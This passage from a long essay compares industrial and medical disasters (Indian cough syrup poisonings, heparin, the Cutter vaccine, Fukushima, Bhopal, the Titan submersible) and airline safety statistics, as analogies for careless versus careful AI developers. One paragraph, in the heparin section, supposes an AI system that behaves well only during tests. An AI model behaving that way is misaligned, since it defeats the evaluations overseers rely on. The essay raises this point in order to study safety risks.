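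The syrups that caused the deaths in Indonesia were made domestically. Prosecutors said that Afi Farma could have tested its ingredients but relied on its supplier's certificates, and a court jailed its chief executive and three other employees. In Uzbekistan, a court convicted 23 people in 2024 over the deaths of 68 children. But *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) found that Maiden and Marion had faced no consequences in India, where both are based, and nor had Digital Vision, a third company linked to child deaths.

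### Coldrif

Sresan Pharmaceutical was a firm of about 15 people in Kanchipuram, in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It made a cough syrup called Coldrif, which sold for 30 rupees, or about 35 US cents. The state laboratory later found that batch SR-13, made in May 2025, was 48.6 percent diethylene glycol (DEG), almost 500 times the limit.

Daily Sabah's *Toxic solvent suspected after cough syrup kills 24 Indian children*, a Reuters report, traced the solvent back through the suppliers:

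1. SK picglobal, a South Korean manufacturer, exported a sealed 215-kilogram drum of propylene glycol to an Indian distributor.
2. The drum reached Jinkushal Aroma, a small supplier that normally blends fragrances for detergents. Somebody broke the seal at its shop, and the solvent went into new containers.
3. On 25 March 2025 Sunrise Biotech, a local distributor, bought some of the solvent, repackaged it again and delivered it to Sresan the same day.

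Neither Indian trader had the licence it needed to handle pharmaceutical ingredients. Both owners said that they did not know the solvent was going into medicine and that they never dealt in DEG. Investigators had not established where the poison got in.

The syrups in The Gambia contained between about 0.7 and 2.5 percent DEG, which could come from badly contaminated propylene glycol. But if a syrup is almost half DEG, most of its solvent must have been DEG. Somebody probably sold or used the wrong liquid, deliberately or by mistake. That liquid may not have come from the Korean drum. The Enforcement Directorate (2025), India's financial crime agency, alleges that Sresan bought industrial-grade materials for cash, without invoices, to cut costs and avoid leaving records.

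The agency also says that the syrup contained 46.28 percent ethylene glycol, but this is probably an error. Together with the DEG, that much ethylene glycol would make the syrup almost entirely poison. ThePrint's *More than 700 cough syrup manufacturers subjected to intense audit* (2025) reports that a minister told parliament that 46.28 percent was the DEG content. Most likely, two laboratories measured the DEG and got slightly different results.

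#### A month to find the cause

In late August, a paediatrician in Parasia, a small town in Madhya Pradesh, began seeing very sick children. ThePrint's *A cough syrup’s trail of death, Kanchipuram to Chhindwara* reports that on 16 September a hospital in Nagpur, a four-hour drive away, warned the district about a cluster of kidney failures. Health workers tested the water and looked for infections spread by rats. They came to suspect Coldrif, a cough syrup, because only one child in each household had fallen ill and nearly every home had a bottle of it.

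The district banned sales on 27 September and sent samples to a laboratory two days later. On the afternoon of 1 October, Madhya Pradesh alerted Tamil Nadu, whose inspectors were at the factory within half an hour. The Tamil Nadu laboratory had a result by 3 October, despite a public holiday. The same two-day test could have stopped the batch before it left the factory in May.

Inspectors at Sresan recorded 39 critical and 325 major breaches of the rules for drug factories and laboratories, according to South First's *‘Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials’* (2025). They found leaking equipment, falsified records, untested water and no working quality department. Four other Sresan syrups passed their tests, so the dirty premises alone probably did not cause the deaths. Sresan's crucial breach was failing to test its raw materials for toxic contaminants.

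#### Could anyone have known?

Inspectors find many breaches when they visit a factory whose medicine has just poisoned children, so these 364 are weak evidence of how Sresan compared with other firms. But there were warnings before the accident. In 2019 the state's drug controller reported that the contents of another Sresan cold medicine did not match its label. The state fined the firm in 2021 and 2023, though only for what the state's health minister called minor violations. An engineer whose company installed the factory's purification unit in 2019 said that Sresan had ignored the company's offers of maintenance.

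The rules required an inspection every year, but state officials told Reuters that nobody had inspected the factory since 2023. According to a Tamil Nadu health association's report, described in South First's *TNHDA flags regulatory gaps in drug monitoring after toxic cough syrup tragedy* (2026), the annual inspections had not happened for at least 14 years, which would cover the whole time since Sresan received its licence in 2011. Outlook India's *CDSCO Investigation Exposes Regulatory Lapses In Coldrif Cough Syrup Case* reports that the national regulator could not make up for the missed inspections because Sresan was not in its databases.

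Sresan therefore counts as a laggard on evidence from before the deaths, but many other manufacturers were laggards too. The national regulator said in October 2025 that several manufacturers were not testing every batch of ingredients (*3 cough syrups, ordered to stop production, none of them were exported*, The Hitavada, 2025). It had also told the World Health Organization (WHO) about DEG in at least three Indian medicines, including Coldrif (*WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India*, Eglovitch, 2025). An inspector ranking syrup makers in 2024 might have put Sresan near the bottom, but alongside many firms that never killed anyone. Nobody knows how many makers skip the test or how many bottles they sell, so nobody can calculate their accident rate.

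#### Counting the deaths

Published death tolls range from about 20 to 30, and the best-supported figure is 26. The lowest figures date from early October 2025, when children were still dying. ThePrint's figure of 24 later that month included three children in Rajasthan, but the minister's list of places that received the contaminated batches does not include Rajasthan, so those deaths may have had another cause. Deccan Chronicle's *Toxic Diethylene Glycol (DEG) in Contaminated Cough Syrup May Be Key Reason* gives 25 for the district of Chhindwara, which includes Parasia. IANS's *Cough syrup deaths* gives 26 for Chhindwara and two neighbouring districts, and Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* still used that number in November 2026. The highest figure, 30, is alleged in the case against Sresan's owner, according to Pahwa's *MP High Court Denies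 Bail To Medicine Manufacturer In Coldrif Cough Syrup* (2026). The true number may be higher than 26, since some families may never have connected a death with the syrup.

#### What happened to the firm and its regulators

Tamil Nadu revoked Sresan's licence on 13 October 2025 and ordered the firm to close, after police had arrested its owner, G. Ranganathan. Prosecutors charged 11 people on 31 December. In July 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court granted bail to a raw-material supplier and a sales representative. The News Minute's *Madhya Pradesh HC grants bail to 2 in connection with cough syrup* reports that the court described the supplier's product as food grade and not substandard. In November, however, the Supreme Court refused bail to the Parasia paediatrician, whom prosecutors accuse of continuing to prescribe the syrup, and in December the High Court refused to release Ranganathan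 on medical grounds.

Some regulators also faced consequences. Tamil Nadu suspended two senior inspectors who had not visited the factory for two years, according to Deccan Herald's *Cough syrup adulteration case Tamil Nadu govt suspends two senior drug inspectors*. Anti-corruption police opened a case against the acting head of the state's drugs department. Madhya Pradesh suspended two inspectors and a deputy director and transferred its drug controller, according to Outlook India's *MP Court Remands Sresen Pharma Owner After Contaminated Coldrif Syrup Kills Children*. By February 2026, officials had audited more than 90 percent of India's cough syrup makers and issued 850 notices demanding corrections, according to Farhat's *After Auditing 90% of Cough Syrup Units, CDSCO Tightens GMP Net* (2026).

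### Why makers skipped the test

Ignorance may explain part of the 1937 disaster, though Massengill could have learned of the danger by reading the literature or giving the elixir to a few animals. It explains much less in the 2025 case, because Ranganathan was a trained pharmacist and Indian syrups had been in the news for killing children abroad only two or three years earlier. A drug maker often does not know what a particular barrel contains, but it can find out by running the test.

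A test costing a cent or two per bottle is affordable even for a syrup that sells for 35 cents. Manufacturers save more by buying cheap solvent, and one that does so knowingly has a reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would force it to throw the solvent away. If the Enforcement Directorate is right about Sresan's purchases, the company might not have tested its solvent even if the test had been free.

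The strongest explanation is that nobody made these firms comply. In 1937 the United States had no rule for Massengill to break. India had rules on testing and inspection, but Tamil Nadu did not enforce them on Sresan. According to the Enforcement Directorate, officials in the state's drugs department were often in touch with Sresan's owner, yet the annual inspections did not take place. The department also had many unfilled posts, so a lack of staff may explain some of its failure. The speed of the national audits after the deaths suggests India could have checked its syrup makers sooner if it had made this a priority.

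### A gap between American regulators

Enforcement can be weak even in a strict country. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Massachusetts, was a compounding pharmacy, which prepares medicines to order for individual patients. States regulated such pharmacies, while the FDA regulated drug factories. NECC operated much like a factory, shipping large orders across the country, and its staff sometimes invented patients' names to make these orders look like prescriptions.

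The FDA had found problems at NECC as early as 2002 and sent it a warning letter in 2006. But courts disagreed about the FDA's powers over compounders, and the agency left most of the enforcement to Massachusetts, which settled with the company instead of closing it. Regulators could therefore have recognised NECC as less careful than its peers years before its disaster.

In 2012 mould contaminated three lots of a steroid that doctors injected near the spine to treat pain. Staff at the New England Compounding Center (NECC) had not sterilised the drug for long enough and had shipped vials before receiving the results of sterility tests. They had also ignored their own samples showing mould and bacteria in the clean rooms. The steroid contained no preservative, and the injections carried the mould close to the brain and spinal cord, where it caused meningitis in many patients. About 14,000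 people received injections from these lots. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections and 64 deaths, and prosecutors later put the deaths above 100. In 2013 Congress clarified the FDA's authority over compounding pharmacies and created a new category for those that supply medicines in bulk.

### When a careful buyer's tests fail

Carelessness explains much less of the heparin disaster of 2007 and 2008. Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines and used in dialysis and heart surgery. Baxter, a large American supplier, bought the active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, whose plant in Changzhou, China, relied on crude heparin from a network of small workshops.

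Somebody in that network added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered version of a substance from animal cartilage. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as heparin and was similar enough to pass the standard tests. In some patients it caused a reaction that widened the blood vessels, and their blood pressure collapsed. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though it could not show that the contaminant had caused each one.

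Baxter had done the tests that the official standards required and had audited the Changzhou plant in 2007, but FDA inspectors later found serious faults there. The FDA had never inspected the plant before the deaths because it had confused the plant with another factory with a similar name. Even if Baxter had repeated the required tests on every vial, the heparin would have passed.

DEG outbreaks happen when manufacturers skip the test or do it badly, because a proper test catches the poison. These outbreaks support the argument about careless AI developers only if careful developers have a similarly reliable way to detect a misaligned system. Without one, a careful developer could, like Baxter, end up with a dangerous product that has passed every test. The comparison is especially close for an AI system that behaves well only during tests, since the heparin adulterant also worked by passing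 the test.

After chemists identified the adulterant in heparin, the FDA published methods for detecting it in March 2008, and regulators and manufacturers in many countries adopted them within months. A few large companies sold most of the heparin in rich countries, and regulators there could block shipments that failed the tests. DEG testing had to reach a far larger number of small syrup makers, many in places that inspectors seldom visited.

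## Operators facing the same hazard: four paired comparisons

Investigators could show what went into Sresan's syrup, but not what a more careful firm would have done with the same drum. Comparing pairs of operators that faced the same hazard, or made the same product, gets us closer to an answer, provided that one operator in each pair already looked less careful before the accident.

### Polio vaccine, 1955

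In April 1955 the US government licensed five companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. All five worked to one federal specification: grow poliovirus, filter out the debris of the cells it grew in, and kill the virus with formaldehyde. Salk held that the formaldehyde killed the virus at a steady rate:

*live virus after t days = starting amount × 10^(−t/D)*

D is the number of days needed to kill nine tenths of the virus. On a logarithmic chart, the amount of surviving virus falls in a straight line over time. A company measured the virus until its tests could no longer find any, then extended the line to work out how much longer to treat the batch.

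That calculation is wrong if some of the virus sits inside clumps, where formaldehyde reaches it slowly. The line then flattens at levels too low to measure. Tests of the finished vaccine could easily miss live virus. If a batch contained one live particle per litre and the company tested half a litre, the chance of missing it would be e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. At one millilitre per dose, about one child in a thousand would still receive live virus.

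Within two weeks, doctors reported paralysis in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian firm. About 400,000 children had received Cutter's vaccine, out of several million vaccinated that spring. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed over 250 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine. Many of the patients were relatives and neighbours who had caught the virus from vaccinated children. Ten people died, and counts of how many were paralysed range from about 160 to 200.

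Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who wrote a history of the episode, found several differences in Cutter's practice. Its filters let cell debris through, it stored filtered virus long enough for clumps to form, and it took too few measurements to plot the line properly. Cutter had warning of the problem, because it had found live virus in about a third of its lots. It threw those away and sold the rest, and the rules did not require it to tell anyone. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys in 1954, but her superiors did not pass the result to the licensing committee.

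Cutter's competitors were not clearly safe, which weakens this comparison. Investigators also linked vaccine from Wyeth, another of the five manufacturers, to a smaller number of paralysed children, though the government did not publicise this. Other companies had also found live virus in some of their lots. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book, lists among the causes problems with testing and an inactivation procedure that the manufacturers did not fully understand. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still made it pay damages.

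Cutter was probably the worst of several companies struggling with a flawed specification. The remedy also suggests this, because the government rewrote the specification for every company, requiring more filtration and larger test samples.

### Two nuclear companies and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the coast. It struck the Onagawa nuclear plant, which belongs to Tohoku Electric, and Fukushima Daiichi, which belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It also struck a second TEPCO plant, Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives these figures:

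| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tohoku Electric | TEPCO | TEPCO |
| Distance from epicentre | 80 km | 150 km | 160 km |
| Height of wave | 13 m | 13 m | 9 m |
| Height of main site | 14.8 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 12 m |
| Height of seawater pumps | 14.8 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| Outside power lines still working | 1 of 5 | None | 1 of 4 |
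| Result | Safe shutdown within half a day | Three meltdowns | Safe shutdown after up to four days |

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps still need power. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut every outside power line, and the diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the generators, batteries and switchboards in the basements. Three reactors melted down over the next three days, and roughly 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

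The difference between the two sites goes back to the 1960s. Both companies initially expected a tsunami of about 3 metres, but Tohoku Electric put its reactors almost 15 metres up. NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say* credits Yanosuke Hirai, the company's vice-president from 1960 to 1975, with much of its caution. At Daiichi, TEPCO dug a 35-metre-high site down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater. That was still about three times the height of the expected tsunami, so the choice looked less reckless then than it does now.

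TEPCO's later use of tsunami research is harder to defend. In 2002 Japan's civil engineers published a new way to calculate wave heights from known earthquakes. It gave 13.6 metres at Onagawa but only 5.7 at Daiichi, because the records contained no great earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO raised some of its pumps in response. In 2008 it tried assuming that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, and separately that the great tsunami of 869 could recur. Under the trench assumption, water could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, and in 2011 the water reached 15.5 metres.

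TEPCO asked for more studies and left the plant as it was. Its staff told the National Research Council that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain and that government agencies did not expect a large one off Fukushima. The Council found the lack of urgency "puzzling", since TEPCO had acted quickly on new information about earthquakes. The Council listed measures cheaper than a new sea wall, such as sealing doorways or moving generators uphill, but was not sure they would have been enough.

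The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) called TEPCO's safety culture the "root cause" of the failures at Daiichi. TEPCO and Tohoku Electric had the same national regulator, which supports this view because weak regulation alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the Carnegie Endowment (2012) thought the accident was preventable and blamed both TEPCO and the regulator for falling short of international best practice. A better regulator might have made TEPCO take the precautions that Tohoku Electric took voluntarily.

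Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground near the plant by more than a metre, which left the plant less than a metre above the wave. The tsunami flooded a basement and disabled two generators, and only one outside power line survived. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts the wave at 14.3 metres, which would make that margin even smaller.

Daini is harder to explain by company culture, because it had the same owner as Daiichi. It also flooded, but the wave was lower and one power line kept working. Its staff laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable and saved all four reactors. The National Research Council thought the outcome could have been far worse without that power line.

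### Bhopal and Institute

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC) at Institute, West Virginia, and through an Indian subsidiary at Bhopal. MIC is a poisonous liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. Late on 2 December 1984, water got into an MIC storage tank at Bhopal. The MIC heated up, and more than 40 tons escaped as a gas that stayed close to the ground. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports close to 3,800 immediate deaths and estimates that as many as 100,000 to 200,000 people suffered serious illness, disability or early death.

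Bhopal had four defences against such a leak, and all of them were missing or too weak:

- Refrigeration should have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved it elsewhere.
- A scrubber should have neutralised the gas, but it was not in operation.
- A flare tower should have burned what was left, but it was out of service because of a corroded pipe.
- A water curtain should have caught escaping gas, but it was corroded and too small for a leak of this size.

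The plants had similar designs, but the National Research Council cites a finding that safety equipment and procedures at Bhopal were "well below" the standard at Institute. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) adds that Institute had computerised monitoring and Bhopal did not, and that cost-cutting had left untrained people in critical jobs. A trade union investigation in 1985 found that Bhopal had cut the operators on each shift of the MIC unit from twelve to six. *04 Double standards of safety*, an account by the campaigner Sathyu, says the company saved about $8 million by building Bhopal with fewer safety systems and ordinary steel.

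People knew about much of this beforehand. American engineers from Union Carbide had listed dozens of hazards at Bhopal in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been predicting a disaster in print. Higher production does not explain why Bhopal failed first. In 1980 Union Carbide produced about 20 times as much MIC in the United States as in India, and the Institute plant had been making it since about 1967.

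#### The sabotage account

Union Carbide blames a saboteur. Ashok Kalelkar, who worked for a consultancy the company had hired, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had attached a water hose to the tank. Indian government scientists and the plant's workers thought instead that staff washing out some pipes had failed to seal them off, so water ran through leaking valves into the tank. Kalelkar replied that the water did not have enough pressure to get that far. The Wikipedia article *Bhopal disaster* records that an Indian court convicted eight former employees of the Indian company over the disaster in 2010.

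The comparison depends less on who let the water in than on what happened next. A plant storing tons of a chemical that reacts violently with water should be able to cope with some getting in, whether through malice or a leaking valve. Union Carbide's answer is that no safety system could have contained so large a reaction. If so, Bhopal's managers can't be blamed for failing to contain it, but the case that Institute was safe is also weaker. Union Carbide's own inspectors had warned in September 1984 that a runaway reaction could happen in Institute's MIC tanks too.

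#### The leak at Institute

After the disaster, Union Carbide stopped making MIC at Institute. Jackson Browning, its vice-president for health, safety and environment, told reporters that the same thing could not happen there. *The Crime of Union Carbide 04* quotes him citing the company's 18 years of experience at the plant. In August 1985, soon after production restarted, the plant leaked a different pesticide chemical, aldicarb oxime, and about 100 people went to hospital. The computer that was supposed to track escaping gas had no data on that chemical.

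Nobody died at Institute, so its record was still far better than Bhopal's. But some of that difference may come from where the plants stood. Many poor people lived close to the Bhopal plant, and they were asleep when the gas leaked. The two countries' regulators also differed. Local officials in Bhopal knew of some of the safety problems but were reluctant to press a large employer, and *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* holds the Indian authorities accountable alongside Union Carbide.

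Union Carbide was the parent of both plants, so this pair does not contrast a careless company with a careful one. The same company can be more careful at home than abroad. Both plants also stored MIC, so the comparison leaves out operators that avoided it, such as Bayer, which made the same pesticide without MIC at a higher cost.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a small company in Washington State, charged passengers up to $250,000 each to visit the wreck of the Titanic, 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023 its submersible Titan imploded at about 3,350 metres. All five people aboard died, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting. Builders of deep submersibles normally use a spherical hull of steel or titanium, which spreads the pressure evenly. OceanGate instead wound a cylinder out of carbon fibre and glued it to titanium ends.

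Most operators of such vessels have them approved by a classification society, a private body that publishes rules for design and construction, sends surveyors to check vessels against them, and can later withdraw its approval. OceanGate refused to do this. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026) quotes a 2019 blog post in which the company conceded that classification helps ensure that vessels meet accepted standards. But the company also said that approval of new designs could take years, and that briefing outsiders on each innovation was "an anathema to rapid innovation".

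The Canadian board counted ten submersibles in the world in 2025 that could reach the Titanic, but did not record how many had classification. William Kohnen, who chaired an industry committee on crewed submersibles, said after the accident that Titan was the only vessel of its kind without certification. State bodies approve some of the others. The US Navy, for example, certifies the research submersible Alvin.

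Rush's critics did not need hindsight. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) documents years of warnings:

- **2018.** Industry specialists drafted a letter saying that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Their society never formally sent it, but Rush saw a draft. OceanGate also dismissed its director of marine operations after he raised safety concerns.
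- **2019.** A pilot found a crack over a metre long in Titan's first hull. OceanGate told customers that trouble with the support ship had delayed the expedition, and fired the engineering director who had refused to approve it. A laboratory test later confirmed that the hull could not safely reach the Titanic, and the company built a new one, again from carbon fibre.
- **2022.** Sensors on the new hull recorded a change in strain after dive 80. OceanGate did not act on the data, and left Titan outdoors through a Newfoundland winter because it could not afford to ship the vessel home.

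The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says that normal engineering practice would be to put full-scale hulls through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate did not do this. It relied on sensors to warn the pilot if the hull began to fail, although nobody had established how much warning they would give.

Titan had reached the seabed near the Titanic 14 times in 2021 and 2022. Five other submersibles have visited the wreck, and the Canadian board lists four incidents involving them, mostly entanglements and strong currents, none fatal. Alvin alone has made more than 5,000 dives, though many were shallower. All the known deaths on trips to the Titanic therefore happened on an OceanGate dive, although the company made only a tiny share of the world's deep dives.

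Claims about the safety of the rest of the industry need some care, because operators do not always report accidents, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada warns. Patrick Lahey, whose company sells classified submersibles, told Lardy (2025), in *Safe Sub Journeys Remain Norm, Despite Titan Implosion*, that such vessels had gone 50 years "without an incident". The Board lists two deaths in a trapped submersible off Florida in 1973 and six in the sinking of a tourist submersible off Egypt in 2025.

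It is unclear whether classification made the difference, because Titan's hull was also unlike its competitors' hulls. In 2012 the film director James Cameron reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, at 10,908 metres, in a submersible without classification, and survived. Nobody died in OceanGate's two shallower submersibles, which also lacked classification while the company ran them. Titan's missing certificate is best read as a sign that OceanGate was unwilling to do tests that surveyors would have demanded and that the hull might well have failed.

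OceanGate knew what the safer practice was, but nobody made the company follow it. When the Bahamas said Titan would need classification to operate there, OceanGate dropped its application to register the vessel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2025), criticised both the voluntary guidance and American regulations as insufficient and, The Maritime Executive reports, concluded that they had "enabled" OceanGate to operate unsafely. The US Coast Guard has since recommended limits on designating submersibles as research vessels, a category with lighter rules.

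### Choosing pairs after the disaster

Anyone who starts from a disaster and looks for a safer operator facing the same hazard will nearly always find something the failed operator did worse. Suppose care had no effect on accidents, and two operators differed on ten practices, with each difference independent and equally likely to favour either one. The chance that the failed operator looks worse on at least one practice is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9 percent, and people will write about that practice. Relying on documents from before the accident helps, but a historian who knows which operator failed still chooses which documents to look for.

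A comparison is less prone to hindsight bias when we know how the difference between operators affected the accident. The height of the ground determined whether water reached TEPCO's switchboards, and refrigeration slows the reaction between methyl isocyanate (MIC) and water. Nobody picked these differences from a long list of possible failings, because they directly affected the accidents. Company culture is much easier to credit or blame in hindsight, which is one reason to trust the evidence about Onagawa's elevation more than the praise for its managers.

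People also have little reason to write up pairs in which the careless operator was lucky and the careful one was not. The fourteen RBMK reactors that did not explode suggest that there may be many careless operators who were lucky. Even in these four comparisons, the more careful operator sometimes caused harm. Wyeth's vaccine paralysed children, and an accident at the Institute plant put about 100 people in hospital.

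The pairs do show that safer practices existed at the time and that comparable operators were using them. TEPCO could have built higher, and OceanGate could have bought a titanium sphere. The polio vaccine is the exception, because Cutter's competitors were following a procedure that none of them fully understood, so they were more like Baxter with its heparin than a syrup maker that tests every barrel.

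Hand-picked pairs cannot show what share of accidents happens at less careful operators. The tsunami comparison comes closest to a fair sample, because it includes all five nuclear plants that the tsunami hit. TEPCO ran two of them, so even if all five had been equally likely to melt down, there would have been a 40 percent chance that the one that did was TEPCO's.

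## Accident rates compared across airlines, countries and drug factories

To work out what share of an industry's accidents happens at careless operators, researchers need to know how many accidents each operator has and how much work it does. Airlines come closest to having such a record, because they make nearly 40 million flights a year and the crash of a large aircraft is hard to hide.

### Deaths per boarding

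Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has worked on measuring airline safety for about four decades. The measure he now prefers is death risk per boarding:

*death risk per boarding = passengers killed ÷ passengers carried*

It measures the chance that a boarding pass drawn at random from all those used in a given period belonged to a passenger who died on the journey.

*World Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2006) uses examples to show serious faults in other common measures. Accidents per mile are misleading because most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is hardly more dangerous than a short one. Counts of destroyed aircraft ignore how many people died. They give equal weight to the Air France jet wrecked at Toronto in 2005, whose 291 passengers all survived, and the Helios jet that crashed near Athens that year, killing all 115 passengers.

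For most of his career Barnett used death risk per flight, which weights each crash by the fraction of passengers killed. He reasoned that a plane hitting a mountain is equally bad news about safety whether it is full or mostly empty. He changed his mind because of aircraft size. *Airline Safety* reports that the planes in fatal crashes over 2008–17 carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights, so treating every flight equally exaggerates the danger to a typical passenger. However, a few large crashes can dominate a count of deaths, and Barnett considers death tolls almost useless for testing whether countries within a group really differ.

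### Three groups of countries

Barnett compares countries because national governments make the important safety rules for airlines and airports. His paper *Moving Up* (2013) describes the three groups he originally used. The first was the traditional First World, including the United States, Western Europe and Japan. The second, the "advancing" nations, combined places that had recently reached First World incomes or life expectancy, such as Singapore and South Korea, with industrialising countries such as Brazil, China and India. All other countries were "less developed".

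These groups were based on economic development rather than crashes, which avoided the circular reasoning of calling a country careless because its planes had crashed. For 2008–17, however, Barnett moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group because of their crash records. Eastern Europe had no passenger deaths, and China's death risk was 1 in 79.6 million boardings, compared with 1 in 7.4 million for the other advancing nations.

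| Group | 2008–17, original groups | 2008–17, revised groups | 2018–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 1 in 28.8 million | 1 in 33.2 million | About 1 in 80 million |
| Middle | 1 in 10.9 million | 1 in 7.4 million | About 1 in 80 million |
| Riskiest | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 1.2 million | About 1 in 2.2 million |

Regrouping countries after seeing their results widens the gap a little. The riskiest group's death risk was 22 times the safest group's under the original grouping and 28 times under the revised one, so the regrouping did not create the gap.

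The figures for 2018–22 come from a later paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, reports that the risk in the riskiest group was 36.5 times the risk in the safest, which gives the 1 in 2.2 million in the table. The middle group had caught up with the safest, but this comparison is based on very few crashes. The two groups together had 153 passenger deaths in five years, 123 of them in one China Eastern crash in 2022.

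#### Did the poorest countries fall behind?

Barnett's findings on whether less developed countries are catching up in air safety have varied with the period and the measure. Death risk per flight in these countries was no lower in 2008–12 than in 2000–07, while the advancing nations cut theirs by a factor of 3.3. In his slides, Barnett wrote that over the decade to 2017 the less developed countries had "if anything lost ground" relative to others. In the abstract of Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, he wrote more cautiously that they did not gain on the rest.

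The risk per boarding in the poorest countries fell a lot. *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, from MIT News, puts it at 1 in 400,000 for 1998–2007, so it fell by a factor of three over the following decade, about as fast as the world average. It then roughly halved by 2018–22. But the safest group of countries improved slightly faster, and the middle group improved about tenfold, so the poorest countries fell further behind.

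#### Their share of the deaths

The published rates are enough to estimate the riskiest group's share of deaths. The worldwide risk in 2018–22 was 1 death per 13.7 million boardings. If *s* is the riskiest group's share of boardings, then

*1/13.7 = (1 − s)/80 + 36.5s/80*

This puts *s* at about 14 percent, and those boardings account for about 85 percent of the deaths.

This is the best statistical support so far for the idea that danger is concentrated among the least careful operators. But it compares countries rather than operators, and an airline in a poor country may have worse runways, weather forecasts and air traffic control as well as worse safety practices.

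### The same routes

One way to separate the airline from its surroundings is to compare airlines on the same routes. Barnett did this in 2006 with jet flights from 2000 to 2005:

| Death risk per jet flight, 2000–05 | First World airlines | Developing World airlines |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Routes between the First and Developing Worlds | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 million |

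On routes that First World airlines shared with other airlines, the difference in safety between them disappeared. First World airlines were nearly nine times as dangerous on those routes as they were overall, which suggests that much of the risk came from the places they flew to. Barnett's rule of thumb was that when two jet airlines compete on a route, safety is very rarely a reason to choose one over the other.

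The test is clever, but accidents on these routes added up to only about four and a half full crashes in six years across both groups of airlines, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The Developing World airlines that fly to London or New York are also likely to be among the best in their countries, so equal records on those routes are weak evidence about an airline that flies only between small domestic airports.

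The effects of airline and place are also hard to separate in Barnett's main figures, because crashes usually happen in the airline's home country. He found nearly identical results whether he assigned each crash to that country or to the one where it happened.

Crash records are even less useful for ranking airlines within rich countries. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) note in *Airlines as baseball players* that differences in death risk between First World airlines are almost never statistically significant. Fatal crashes are so rare there that even a large difference in their number between two airlines could easily be due to chance. So one of the leading airlines might be less safe than the others for decades without this being clear from its crash record.

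### One year of airline accidents

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publishes figures that divide airlines by whether they have passed a safety audit instead of by country. It runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) and keeps a registry of the airlines that have passed, which listed about 450 in January 2026. Absence from the registry is a crude sign of carelessness, but an observer could check it before an accident.

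IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) reports 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. The five-year averages were similar, at 0.92 and 2.40, so 2025 was not unusual by this measure.

Most of these accidents were far from catastrophic, and only eight of the 51 were fatal. The most common type was a tail strike, in which the tail hits the runway. IATA counts an event as an accident if it kills someone, destroys the aircraft or does major damage costing more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower.

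IATA also calculates "fatality risk", which adds up the fraction of people on board who died in each accident and divides by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as one total loss, and a crash that kills half counts as half. Multiplying the rates by the number of flights gives each group's share:

| 2025 | Airlines on the registry | Other airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 79% | 21% |
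| Accidents | 30 (59%) | 21 (41%) |
| Total losses, from the fatality risk | About 2.9 (44%) | About 3.7 (56%) |
| Deaths on board | At least 77% | At most 23% |

The other airlines had 2.6 times the accident rate of registered airlines but a minority of the accidents, because registered airlines flew 3.7 times as much. The others would have had most of the accidents only if their rate had been more than 3.7 times as high. They did have most of the accidents in which the aircraft was a total loss, but their share of the deaths was close to their share of the flights. Whether "most of the risk" lies with the less careful airlines therefore depends on whether risk is measured by accidents, total losses or deaths.

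#### Two crashes

IATA calculates that two crashes at registered airlines, Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, accounted for over 77 percent of the year's deaths on board. This is why deaths show a different pattern from total losses.

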